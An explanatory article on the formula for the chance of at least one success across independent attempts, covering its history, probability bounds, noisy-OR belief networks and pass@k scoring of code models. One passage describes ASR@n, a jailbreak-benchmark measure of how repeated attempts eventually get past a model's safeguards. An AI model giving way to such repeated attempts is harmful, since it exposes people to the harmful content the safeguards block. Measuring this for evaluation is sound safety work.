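# Repeated Independent Attempts: How the Chance of at Least One Success Grows, and Why the Returns Diminish

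## The chance of at least one success in several tries

If several attempts are independent and the k-th succeeds with probability p_k, the chance of at least one success is 1 − ∏(1 − p_k), where ∏ means "multiply together over all the attempts". This is one of the oldest calculations in probability theory, and gamblers in the seventeenth century needed it to price bets on dice. Researchers now apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because a model can answer the same question many times and be right only some of the time.

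### Attempts, success probability and independence

An attempt is one try that either succeeds or fails. For example, rolling a die to get a six is an attempt, and its success probability, written p, is 1/6. Two attempts are independent if the outcome of one does not affect the outcome of the other.

Independence is a simple idea that is easy to misapply. In *Correspondence on the Problem of Points* (1654), Pascal and Fermat disagreed about the value of a single throw to a player who has bet on throwing a six within eight throws and has already failed three times. The opponent offers to pay the player to give up the fourth throw. Pascal had valued it at 125/1296 of the stakes, about a tenth. Fermat answered that nobody had won anything on the first three throws, so the whole stake was still to be won and the fourth throw was worth a sixth of it, like any other. Pascal's figure is the chance,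 before any throw, that the first six will come on the fourth.

A language model, like a die, can give a different result on each try. It writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Higher values make the model try more varied options, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report on a joint test by government AI institutes. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token. Apart from outside sources of randomness, the model then gives the same answer every time, so its probability of success on a question is either 0 or 1 and a second attempt doesn't help. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) starts its analysis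 from this case.

At temperatures above zero, a model's answers to the same prompt vary. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports no duplicates among the 100 samples drawn for each combination of prompt and temperature in a calibration run. Differently worded answers can all be wrong, but outcomes vary too. Seah and colleagues gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 cybersecurity puzzles. One model solved 45 of the puzzles (57%) on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so for 39 (49%).

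A model's attempts are independent if, for a given problem with success probability p, they do not affect one another. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, states the assumption in this conditional form. The condition matters because a hard problem produces long runs of failures, which can look like dependence. Each failure suggests to an observer who does not know p that the problem is hard, but it does not affect the next attempt.

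### Deriving the formula

Success can come on any one attempt or on several, so counting the ways to succeed is awkward. The only way to have no success is for every attempt to fail.

Attempt k fails with probability 1 − p_k. The probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate probabilities, so the chance that all n attempts fail, the miss rate, is

(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n) = ∏(1 − p_k).

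Either every attempt fails or at least one succeeds, and the two probabilities must add up to 1. Therefore

P(at least one success) = 1 − ∏(1 − p_k).

Suppose three attempts have success probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the chance of at least one success is 64%, whatever the order of the attempts. Unequal probabilities arise when someone changes the model or its settings between attempts. Orly and colleagues, for instance, multiply the failure probabilities of attempts made at different temperatures.

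When every attempt has the same success probability p, the product becomes a power:

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The chance of at least one six in four throws of a die is therefore 1 − (5/6)^4 = 671/1296, or 51.8%. In his letter, Fermat valued the first four throws, as assessed before the game, at 1/6, 5/36, 25/216 and 125/1296 of the stakes, which add up to the same total. Each value is the chance that the first six comes on that throw.

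When p = 1%, the formula gives a chance of at least one success in 100 attempts of 1 − 0.99^100 = 63.4%, not 100%. Batches of 100 attempts contain one success on average, but the successes are not spread evenly. About 37% of batches contain none, another 37% contain exactly one, and the remaining 26% contain two or more. Adding up the p_k counts the extra successes in that last group, even though a batch needs only one, so the sum can overstate the chance of at least one success but never understate it.

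### How many attempts a target takes

The formula also runs backwards. Let t be the target, the chance of at least one success that someone wants to reach. The requirement 1 − (1 − p)^n ≥ t is the same as (1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − t. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − t). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − t) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number. At p = 1%, an even chance takes 69 attempts, a 95% chance takes 299 and a 99% chance takes 459. No finite number reaches 100%. The table sets these counts beside those for an attempt ten times likelier to succeed and one ten times less likely.

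| Success probability of one attempt | Attempts for 50% | Attempts for 95% | Attempts for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Each column grows by a factor of roughly ten from row to row, and a shortcut explains why. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

n ≈ ln(1/(1 − t)) / p.

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give both the exact rule and this approximation. They also note that no number of attempts is enough if p = 0, and that one is enough if p = 1. The approximate number of attempts needed is about 0.69/p for an even chance of at least one success, 3.0/p for a 95% chance and 4.6/p for a 99% chance. With the logarithm left unrounded, the approximation is slightly too high because −ln(1 − p) is a little larger than p. The error becomes noticeable at p = 10%, where the approximation gives about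 46 attempts for a 99% chance but 44 are enough.

By the same approximation, the 63% chance found above applies for any small p: making 1/p attempts gives a chance of about 1 − 1/e, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. Orly and colleagues define the hardness of a question as the number of attempts that brings the chance of at least one correct answer to 1 − 1/e. A question that a model answers correctly 1% of the time has a hardness of 99.5.

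Scaling the number of attempts in exact proportion to the odds is a very old mistake. The letters of Pascal and Fermat record it as an error by the Chevalier de Méré, who had brought Pascal questions about dice. De Méré knew that a bet on a six in four throws of a die is favourable, by 671 to 625. A pair of dice has 36 outcomes where one die has 6, and 24 is to 36 as 4 is to 6, so he expected a bet on a double six in 24 throws to be favourable too. The chance is actually 49.1%, and he concluded that arithmetic contradicted itself. The exact rule puts the break-even point at 3.8 throws for the single die and 24.6 for the pair, or 0.63 and 0.68 of the number of outcomes. This ratio rises towards a limit of 0.693 as the number of outcomes grows. Both of de Méré's bets used a ratio of 0.67, which is enough for one die but slightly too low for two.

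De Moivre solved the problem in general in *The Doctrine of Chances*, starting, as above, from the chance that every trial fails. In the 1756 edition, he finds the number of trials needed for an even chance of at least one success by multiplying the odds against success in a single trial by 0.7. For a lottery with 39 blanks to every prize, like the one held in 1710, this gives 27 or 28 tickets. For odds of 99 to 1 against (p = 1%), it gives 69.3 trials.

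### Three uses in AI

The first use is pass@k, a score for models that write programs or solve problems. It measures the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces it to the 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on Codex, a model that writes code. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the score on a single problem i as 1 − (1 − p_i)^k, where p_i is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. The overall score is the average of these scores across a set of problems. A second try helps the user if the user has a verifier, which is a check that marks an answer right or wrong, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for a proof. With good tests, for example, a programmer who samples ten programs can discard nine that fail and keep the one that works.

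Often no such check exists, or it takes too many resources to run on every answer. The usual substitute is best-of-n, which draws n answers and returns the one that a scoring rule ranks highest. The scoring rule is usually a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a numerical rating. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) stresses that this rating is only a stand-in for a verifier's verdict. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) splits the method into generating and selecting. The formula covers only generating. A second try helps the user only if the scoring rule then ranks the right answer highest, and each extra draw also gives a wrong answer another chance to score well.

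The third use concerns safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Attack success rate at n, or ASR@n, is the share of harmful requests or attack scenarios for which at least one of n attempts gets past the safeguards. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that this is a fraction of requests, not of responses. In its example, if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ASR@90 is about 60%, although no single attempt has become more effective. Here, extra attempts benefit the attacker. The developer needs the safeguards to hold on every attempt, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n, the miss rate.

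Like that developer, a bank that hands its paperwork to an AI agent wants the work done properly every time. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, a Gemini model completed 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts, a pass@8 of 76%, but completed none in all eight. Seah and colleagues make the same distinction, recommending pass@10 for cases where one success is enough.

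### What the formula assumes

In all three uses the arithmetic rests on assumptions that dice satisfy almost perfectly and language models satisfy less well.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. An attacker who reads each refusal and changes the next request accordingly breaks this assumption, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that the formula may then not hold. Miscounting attempts also makes the formula misleading, and *Beyond Pass@k* objects to treating ten tests run on one program as ten programs. When attempts share a cause of failure, the chance that they all fail is no longer the product of their individual chances of failure. Zhao and Ren add that the correlation between each pair of attempts is not enough to determine this chance.

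The formula also requires the value of p for the specific problem. In the tests by Seah and colleagues, both models failed one puzzle on all ten attempts, probably because the test environment could not download a file that the puzzle required. If so, p was effectively zero and even a thousand attempts would not have helped. But ten failures in ten attempts are not enough to show that p is zero, since a puzzle with p = 5% would produce the same result about 60% of the time. An average over many problems cannot replace the individual values. Iyengar gives the example of a model that solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Applying the formula to that average gives a 96% chance of success within ten attempts, while the solve rates measured problem by problem give 61%.

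Finally, a success is useful only if someone can recognise it. A six on a die is obvious, but a correct proof is hard to pick out from a hundred plausible ones. Without a perfect verifier, people rely on checks that make mistakes, and different checks often make the same ones. On a standard set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers each got past at least six of the eight language models acting as judges.

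## Before language models: bounds, diminishing gains and the noisy-OR rule

Let P be the chance of at least one success, 1 − ∏(1 − p_k), where p_k is the chance that attempt k succeeds, and let S be the sum of the p_k, which is also the average number of successes. Long before language models, mathematicians had worked out how P changes when one attempt improves or another is added, and how far P can fall below S. By the 1980s the formula was also used to model how several causes can each produce the same effect, and a computer program used it to diagnose sick apple trees.

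### Improving one attempt

Hold every attempt fixed except attempt k. Let M_k be the miss rate of the others, which is the product of (1 − p_j) over every j other than k. Then

P = 1 − (1 − p_k) × M_k = (1 − M_k) + M_k × p_k.

This is a linear function of p_k. It equals 1 − M_k when p_k is 0, which is the chance that at least one other attempt succeeds, and it rises with slope M_k, because improving attempt k matters only when all the others fail. M_k is a probability, so the slope lies between 0 and 1. Raising p_k therefore never lowers P, and raising it by one percentage point raises P by at most one point.

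A function is multilinear if it is a straight line in each variable when the others are held fixed. P is multilinear, but it is not linear in all the p_k at once. For two attempts, P = p_1 + p_2 − p_1 × p_2, so P less than doubles when both probabilities double.

The earlier example of three attempts at 50%, 20% and 10% has P = 64%. The slope M_k is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the first attempt, 0.45 for the second and 0.40 for the third, so an extra percentage point raises P most when it goes to the attempt that is already strongest. This holds in general because M_k = (1 − P)/(1 − p_k), which is largest for the attempt with the largest p_k.

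### Adding an attempt

A new attempt with success probability p_new helps only if every existing attempt fails, so it raises P by

p_new × (1 − P).

When all attempts have the same p, attempt n + 1 adds p(1 − p)^n to the chance of at least one success. At p = 1%, the first attempt adds 1 percentage point, the 101st adds 0.37 points and the 301st adds 0.05. Later attempts are as likely to succeed as the first, but they add less because an earlier attempt is more likely to have succeeded already.

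The general property behind this is submodularity, which means that an attempt raises the chance of at least one success by no more when added to a larger set of attempts than when added to a smaller set inside it. For independent attempts, the gain is p_new times the set's miss rate, and each attempt added to the set multiplies that miss rate by at most 1. Submodularity also holds without independence. The gain is always the chance that the new attempt succeeds while every attempt in the set fails, and enlarging the set cannot increase that chance.

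Submodularity means that a given attempt adds no more to a larger set of attempts than to a smaller set contained in it, but gains can still rise along a sequence of different attempts. Three attempts with success chances of 50%, 20% and 10% add 50, 10 and 4 percentage points in that order, and 10, 18 and 36 in the reverse order. Both orders end at 64%. If p_k is the chance that attempt k succeeds, the next attempt adds more than attempt k did whenever p_(k+1) is greater than p_k/(1 − p_k). After an attempt at 10%, the next one therefore needs a chance above 11.1%. Gains never grow if the attempts are made in order from strongest to weakest.

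### Bounds on P

The simplest upper limit is the union bound, P ≤ min(1, S). If at least one attempt succeeds, exactly one attempt is the first to succeed. The chance that attempt k is the first is at most p_k, since attempt k must succeed to be the first. Adding these chances over all attempts gives P ≤ S, and no probability exceeds 1.

The simplest lower limit is the largest single p_k, because the other attempts cannot undo a success on the best one. Both limits are implicit in George Boole's work of 1854, and Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935. Neither proof assumes independence, and without that assumption no tighter limits are possible. A hundred attempts at 1% each have a 1% chance of at least one success if they all succeed or fail together, a 63.4% chance if they are independent, and a 100% chance if exactly one of them always succeeds.

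Statisticians use the union bound when they want several estimates to be right at once. Suppose someone wants a 95% chance that five estimates are all correct. Making each one 99% reliable is enough, because the chance of at least one error is then at most 5%, however the errors depend on one another. If the errors were independent, that chance would be 4.9%, so assuming independence would barely change the result in this case.

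This method carries the name of Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, who in 1936 published a family of inequalities that extend Boole's. The first lower bound in the family subtracts the chance of each pair of attempts succeeding together:

P ≥ S − (sum of p_i × p_j over all pairs).

To prove this, suppose that m attempts succeed. The sum S counts this case m times, and the sum over pairs counts it m(m − 1)/2 times. The difference is 0 when m is 0, 1 when m is 1 or 2, and at most 0 when m is 3 or more. It is therefore at most 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 if none does, so its average is at most P. The same argument works for dependent attempts if the product is replaced by the actual chance that both attempts in a pair succeed.

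The shortcut "n times p" is never too low, and because the sum over pairs is at most S²/2, it is too high by at most that amount. At S = 0.1, the error is at most half a percentage point, or a twentieth of the estimate. At S = 0.5, the limit rises to 12.5 points. For example, 50 attempts at 1% have a 39.5% chance of at least one success, 10.5 points below the estimate of 50%. The shortcut is a valid upper bound for any n and p, but it is uninformative once it passes 1.

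Bonferroni's lower bound fails for large S, where the subtracted term outgrows S and the bound turns negative. Kai Lai Chung and Paul Erdős published one in 1952 that uses the same information about pairs and always stays positive. It divides S² by the average of the squared number of successes. For independent attempts with equal p this gives

P ≥ S² / (S + n(n − 1)p²).

A stronger bound is available if the attempts are independent. The curve e^(−x) never drops below its tangent at zero, the line 1 − x, so 1 − p_k ≤ e^(−p_k) for every attempt. Multiplying these inequalities together shows that the miss rate is at most e^(−S), and therefore

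P ≥ 1 − e^(−S) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × min(1, S).

The second step holds because 1 − e^(−S) is concave, which means it bends downwards, so between any two of its points it lies above the straight line joining them. From S = 0 to S = 1 that line is (1 − 1/e) × S, and beyond S = 1 the curve keeps rising. Since 1 − 1/e is about 0.632, the chance that at least one independent attempt succeeds is always at least 63.2% of the union bound (capped at 1). The table compares the bounds for attempts at p = 1%.

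| | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound, min(1, S) | 1% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Exact P | 1% | 9.56% | 63.40% | 95.10% |
| 1 − e^(−S) | 0.995% | 9.52% | 63.21% | 95.02% |
| Chung and Erdős | 1% | 9.17% | 50.25% | 75.19% |
| Bonferroni | 1% | 9.55% | 50.50% | below 0 |
| (1 − 1/e) × min(1, S) | 0.63% | 6.32% | 63.21% | 63.21% |
| Largest p_k | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

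For small p, 1 − e^(−S) is close enough to the exact value to serve as an estimate. Bonferroni's bound is even closer at n = 10, but at p = 1% it never exceeds 50.5%, however many attempts there are.

### A use in approximation algorithms

The weakest of the exponential bounds is useful because it compares P with min(1, S), which is much easier to optimise. Goemans and Williamson (1994), in *New 3/4-Approximation Algorithms for the Maximum Satisfiability Problem*, apply it to the MAX SAT problem. The input is a list of weighted clauses, such as "x or y or not z", and the goal is to set each variable to true or false so that the total weight of the satisfied clauses is as large as possible. A clause is satisfied if at least one of its parts is true, just as a series of attempts succeeds if at least one attempt does. Finding the best assignment is believed to take impractically long for large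 inputs, so computer scientists look for fast methods that guarantee at least a fixed share of the maximum weight.

Goemans and Williamson first let each variable take any value between 0 and 1. A clause whose parts have values adding up to S gets a credit of min(1, S), and linear programming finds the values that maximise the total credit. This maximum is at least as high as the total for any true-or-false assignment. They then treat the values as probabilities and make each variable true or false at random, independently of the others. Each clause comes out true with probability P, so the random assignment achieves on average at least 63.2% of the maximum.

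The guarantee is better for short clauses. For a clause of k parts it is 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, which is 100% for one part, 75% for two and about 70% for three. An older algorithm by Johnson does better on long clauses. It in effect flips a fair coin for every variable, so it satisfies a clause of k parts with probability 1 − 1/2^k, which is 50%, 75% and 87.5% for one, two and three parts. The two figures average at least 75% for every k, so running both algorithms and keeping the better result gives at least three quarters of the best possible weight.

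The expected weight is multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each variable's probability when the others are fixed. It is therefore highest when that probability is 0 or 1. Setting the probabilities one at a time to whichever of these values gives the higher expected weight produces a definite assignment that is at least as good as the random average.

### Equal and unequal attempts

Goemans and Williamson's proof also answers a question about how to divide a fixed S among n attempts at one target. It relies on a classical inequality: among non-negative numbers with a given average, the product is greatest when all of them are equal. For the failure probabilities this means

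∏(1 − p_k) ≤ (1 − S/n)^n.

The right-hand side is the miss rate of n equal attempts with the same S, so unequal attempts do at least as well as equal ones. Two attempts at 50% have a 75% chance of at least one success, while one at 90% and one at 10% have a 91% chance. Both pairs average one success, but the equal pair succeeds twice 25% of the time and the unequal pair only 9% of the time, so the unequal pair has fewer redundant successes.

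The effect is small unless some attempt has a high chance of success. Replacing 100 attempts at 1% with 50 attempts at 2% raises P only from 63.4% to 63.6%. If one attempt has a 50% chance and the other 99 have about 0.5% each, P rises to 69.7%.

All this applies to attempts at a single target. Differences in p between problems have the opposite effect on an average score, as in Iyengar's mathematics example.

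### A scale on which attempts add up

Taking the logarithm of the miss rate turns the product into a sum:

−ln(1 − P) = sum of −ln(1 − p_k).

On this scale each attempt makes a fixed contribution, regardless of the others. The attempts at 50%, 20% and 10% contribute 0.693, 0.223 and 0.105, which total 1.022, and 1 − e^(−1.022) recovers the 64%. Whole batches combine the same way. If one batch has a 70% chance of at least one success and another has an 80% chance, their contributions of 1.204 and 1.609 add up to 2.813, or a 94% chance for the two together.

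Gains do not diminish on this logarithmic scale. Each attempt with a 1% chance of success adds 0.01005, whether it is the first or the three-hundredth. Later attempts raise P by less because P is already closer to 100%. The scale suits someone who cares about the miss rate itself, since each additional 0.693 halves that rate.

### From parallel parts to causes

Reliability engineers apply the formula to spare parts. Suppose a plant needs at least one of three pumps, and each pump works with probability 90%. Engineers call these pumps parallel, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%. If the plant needed all three, the pumps would be in series, and the chance that they all work would be 0.9³ = 72.9%. Both calculations assume that the pumps fail independently. If a power cut can stop all three, the first figure could be far too high.

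From here it is a short step to causes in general. In 1961 the statistician I. J. Good published "A Causal Calculus", which tried to measure how strongly one event tends to bring about another. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, places Good in the early history of causal diagrams, for drawing networks of yes-or-no variables with "disjunctive" causes, any one of which can produce the effect. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, gives Good's measure of the strength of a cause C of an effect E as

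log[(1 − P(E without C)) / (1 − P(E with C))].

In Good's firing squad example, the captain's shout of "Fire" causes death as strongly as the prisoner's survival would count as evidence against the shout, measured by weight of evidence. For independent causes, this measure reduces to the additive scale above. If the background causes fail with probability 1 − b and C fails with probability 1 − p, the probability of no effect without C, divided by the probability with C, is (1 − b)/((1 − b)(1 − p)). The background cancels, and taking the logarithm gives −ln(1 − p).

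In *Probabilistic Causality*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon notes that Good, unlike Hans Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes, tried to put numbers on causal chains and networks, but he finds all three theories seriously flawed. One objection concerns results that come about "the hard way". In Salmon's example, a player tosses a four-sided die and then draws a card, hoping for red. If the die lands on side 4, the player has to draw from a poor deck in which a quarter of the cards are red. The chance of red is 62.5% before the toss and 25% after a 4. A player who tosses a 4 and still draws red has won by way of that toss, even though it lowered the chance of winning. Salmon grants that Good had a way of handling such examples. The formula 1 − ∏(1 − p_k) cannot handle them by itself, because raising any p_k or adding a cause never makes the effect less likely.

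### The noisy-OR rule and its leak

In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers began using the formula in belief networks. A belief network is a diagram whose nodes stand for uncertain facts and whose arrows stand for direct influences, with probabilities attached. Early versions were trees, in which a finding could have only one direct cause. *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (Kim and Pearl, 1983) extended the method to findings with several causes.

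If a finding has n possible causes, each present or absent, a full description needs a probability for each of the 2^n combinations. Ten causes require 1,024 numbers, which no expert can supply reliably. The noisy-OR rule needs only one number per cause. In an ordinary OR gate, the output is on if any input is on. In a noisy-OR gate, each input that is on independently turns the output on with its own probability p_k, so the chance of the effect is 1 − ∏(1 − p_k) over the causes that are present. The rule is usually credited to Judea Pearl's 1986 paper, *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*. *Abstraction in Belief Networks*, a later paper on medical diagnosis, adds that Peng and Reggia proposed it independently in the same year.

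In *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, Henrion (1987) applied the noisy-OR rule in a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root damage in apple trees, which he built after interviewing a plant pathologist with ten years' experience. He states two conditions for using the rule. Each cause must have some probability of being sufficient to produce the effect by itself, and this probability must not depend on which other causes are present. The causes may occur together, but whether one of them, once present, produces the effect must be independent of whether the others do.

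No list of causes is complete, so Henrion adds a base rate for everything that the list leaves out. Other writers call it the leak. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) treats it as one more cause that is always present. In Henrion's example, apple trees sometimes keep growing late in the season, which makes them vulnerable to cold. The pathologist put the chance of late growth at 10% with none of the listed causes, 60% after a warm autumn and 80% after late pruning. The last two figures already include the leak, so the calculation must take it out of each before combining them:

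| Cause | Chance of late growth with this cause alone | Chance that the cause itself fails |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 10% | 0.9 |
| Warm autumn | 60% | 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.444 |
| Late pruning | 80% | 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.222 |

With both causes present, late growth is absent only if all three fail. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.444 × 0.222 = 0.089, so the chance of late growth is 91%. The pathologist's own estimate for this combination was 90%.

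The rule also did fairly well on a symptom with more complicated causes, the loss of fine root hairs. It needed five numbers instead of 18, and the results differed from the pathologist's direct estimates by 0.15 at most, with a standard deviation of 0.06. This is evidence that the rule can reproduce an expert's judgement. Henrion did not compare the results with counts from orchards, and the expert could have made the same mistakes in both sets of estimates.

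The conditions for noisy-OR did not hold in another part of the network. The pathologist judged that waterlogging and winter cold had the same effect on the roots whether one or both were present. Under noisy-OR, the second stress would have raised the chance of damage further, so Henrion merged the two into a single variable.

### Working backwards from effect to cause

Diagnosis uses the rule in reverse, to infer the likely causes of a finding. Suppose 20% of trees have had late pruning, 30% have had a warm autumn, and the two are unrelated. These two percentages are invented for illustration, and the other figures are the pathologist's.

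Among trees with late pruning, the chance of late growth is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 91.1% = 83.3%. Among trees without late pruning, it is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%. Out of all trees, 0.2 × 83.3% = 16.7% have both late pruning and late growth, and 0.8 × 25% = 20% have late growth without late pruning. If a tree shows late growth, the chance that someone pruned it late is 16.7/36.7, or 45%.

If the grower remembers that the autumn was warm, the chance of late pruning drops to 28%, because the weather already accounts for much of the growth. If the autumn was not warm, the chance rises to 67%. Pearl uses the term "explaining away" for this pattern, in which two unrelated causes become related once their common effect is known.

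It happens only when the effect is present. If the tree shows no late growth, the chance of late pruning is 5.3%, and learning about the weather doesn't change it. The absence of growth means that every cause failed, and the probability of that is a product with a separate factor for each cause. Because of this difference, the algorithm in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* takes time that grows exponentially with the number of findings that are present, while absent findings add little time.

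Medical versions of the model assume more than noisy-OR itself does. The same algorithm requires that diseases occur independently, and that findings are independent once the patient's diseases are fixed. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* adds that a finding, once present, must stay present whatever other diseases the patient contracts. Real diseases sometimes violate such assumptions. *Counterfactual diagnosis* shows that noisy-OR amounts to multiplying the relative risks of the finding's absence. It acknowledges that interactions between diseases will make this product inexact, but uses it as a good approximation.

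Henrion proves that an error in the probability of a cause produces an error no larger in the probability of its effect, a limit like the slope limit on P. Errors can grow in the other direction, from effect to cause. In one case, the weather records pointed to cold stress in the region, but nobody had reported any. The pathologist had estimated a 0.025 chance of no reports during real cold stress, which made the probability of cold stress 0.33. An estimate of 0.1 would have made it 0.67.

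### Cheng's causal power

In 1997 the psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed a theory of how people judge the strength of a cause from what they observe. Cheng's measure, causal power, is

(P(E with C) − P(E without C)) / (1 − P(E without C)).

For the warm autumn this is (0.6 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.556, which equals the success probability that remains after removing the leak. Glymour (1998) shows in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes* that the two values match because Cheng's theory is a noisy-OR model with one observed cause and an unobserved background. Dividing by 1 − P(E without C) corrects for the cases in which the effect would have happened anyway.

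The estimate requires the cause to be independent of the background. If growers also used more fertiliser in warm autumns, the estimate for the weather would include some of the fertiliser's effect. The estimate also requires that no unobserved cause blocks the observed one. Glymour points out that if one does, the observed cause's power cannot be recovered from the frequencies, even with experiments on that cause.

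Glymour also uses the model to ask how often a cause was responsible for an effect that did occur, a question that comes up in court. The data cover leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah and their exposure to fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. There were 30 deaths in about 691,000 person-years of high exposure (4.3 per 100,000) and 16 in about 590,000 person-years of low exposure (2.7 per 100,000). The difference between the rates is the gain p_new × (1 − P), where exposure is the new attempt and all other causes are the existing ones. Dividing this difference by the higher rate gives a probability of about 38% that exposure alone caused a given death in the high-exposure group. This estimate, too, depends on the assumption that exposure is unrelated to the other causes of leukaemia.

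Good's and Cheng's measures are two versions of one quantity. Sprenger gives the conversion: Cheng's power equals 1 − e^(−g), where g is Good's measure with natural logarithms. Both measures leave out the background, which makes them convenient for combining causes but is also closely related to Sprenger's objection to them. He argues that causal strength should be the difference P(E with C) − P(E without C), because someone deciding whether to intervene needs to know how much the intervention will change the chance of E. For repeated attempts, Cheng's power is p_new and Sprenger's difference is p_new × (1 − P).

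A cause can be very likely to produce an effect without making the effect much more likely overall. In one of Sprenger's examples, an assassin poisons a king's wine while a reliable second assassin waits to shoot the king if he doesn't drink it. The poison is almost certain to kill him, but it barely changes his chance of dying.

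## 2019 to 2021: pass@k becomes a standard score for code models

Between 2019 and 2021, pass@k became a standard way to compare models that write programs. It suits these models because a test suite can serve as the verifier. A model's true success probability p on a problem is unknown, so researchers have to estimate the score from a limited number of samples.

### From matching text to running tests

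Earlier work mostly compared a generated program with a reference solution, using either exact match or BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences from machine translation. Both methods penalise correct programs that differ from the reference. For example, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) note in *SPoC* that "if (b)" and "if (b == true)" do the same thing when b is a true-or-false variable. They instead counted a program as correct only if it compiled and passed a set of tests.

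Kulal and colleagues translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description in English, into C++. Their translation model proposed up to 100 versions of each line. Its first choice was right for about 85% of lines, but the programs had about 15 lines on average, and one wrong line can make a program fail. Using the first choice for every line produced a working program 25.6% of the time. Searching through other combinations raised this to 44.7% within 100 trials, where a trial meant compiling a program and running it on the tests. The researchers called this measure the success rate at B, where B is the maximum number of trials. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) used the same kind of score on the same data.

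These trials were not independent, because the search tried combinations in order of estimated probability and never repeated one, and its better variants used compiler errors to decide what to try next. In the test set of new problems, 44.8% of programs had at least one line for which none of the 100 versions was correct, so the search could not have solved more than 55.2% even with unlimited trials.

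### Codex and HumanEval

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) credited pass@k to Kulal and colleagues, but Chen's group drew each program independently from the same model, Codex. OpenAI made Codex by training a GPT language model further on Python code from GitHub. Chen and colleagues argued for judging programs by tests because human developers judge code that way. They also found that incorrect programs often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones.

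For the evaluation they wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. The table gives their results for two sizes of Codex and for GPT-J, an earlier open model.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
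| Codex, 300 million parameters | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 70.2% instead of 72.3% for 100 samples. Either way, the largest Codex model could solve most of the problems given enough attempts, although researchers still disagree on what such a score implies about a model's ability.

As in Iyengar's mathematics example, applying the formula to the average success rate gives far too high a figure. At p = 28.8%, it gives 97% for ten attempts, when the actual figure is 47%. Unequal difficulty among problems is enough to produce this kind of shortfall, though Walker, in *HumanEval*, attributes it to dependence between attempts. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which the largest model had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, 100 attempts make success almost certain on the first two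 but give only a 39% chance on the third.

Extra attempts raised scores by a larger factor on harder problems. On APPS, a collection of problems from coding websites, 1,000 attempts raised the share of introductory problems solved from 4.1% to 25.0%, and the share of competition problems from 0.02% to 3.2%. Chen and colleagues got most of the gain on the introductory problems with a simple verifier. They discarded programs that failed the three examples in the problem statement, and a single pick from the rest was correct 22.8% of the time.

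HumanEval is now mainly of historical interest. Walker writes that it is saturated as of October 2026 and that developers of leading models report it only for base models (those without later training as assistants), if at all. OpenAI's o1-preview already reached a pass@1 of 96.3% in 2024. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, finds that even HumanEval+, which has many more tests, is near its ceiling for the strongest models. It is also likely contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems in training. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a perfect score for Claude Opus 4.6 on HumanEvalFix, a variant in which the model repairs faulty functions.

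### Estimating pass@k from n samples

The most direct way to measure pass@k is to draw k programs for each problem and record whether any of them passes. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated the chance that k programs picked at random from the 200 would include at least one of the c correct ones.

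Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. Of these choices, C(n − c, k) contain only incorrect programs, so the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

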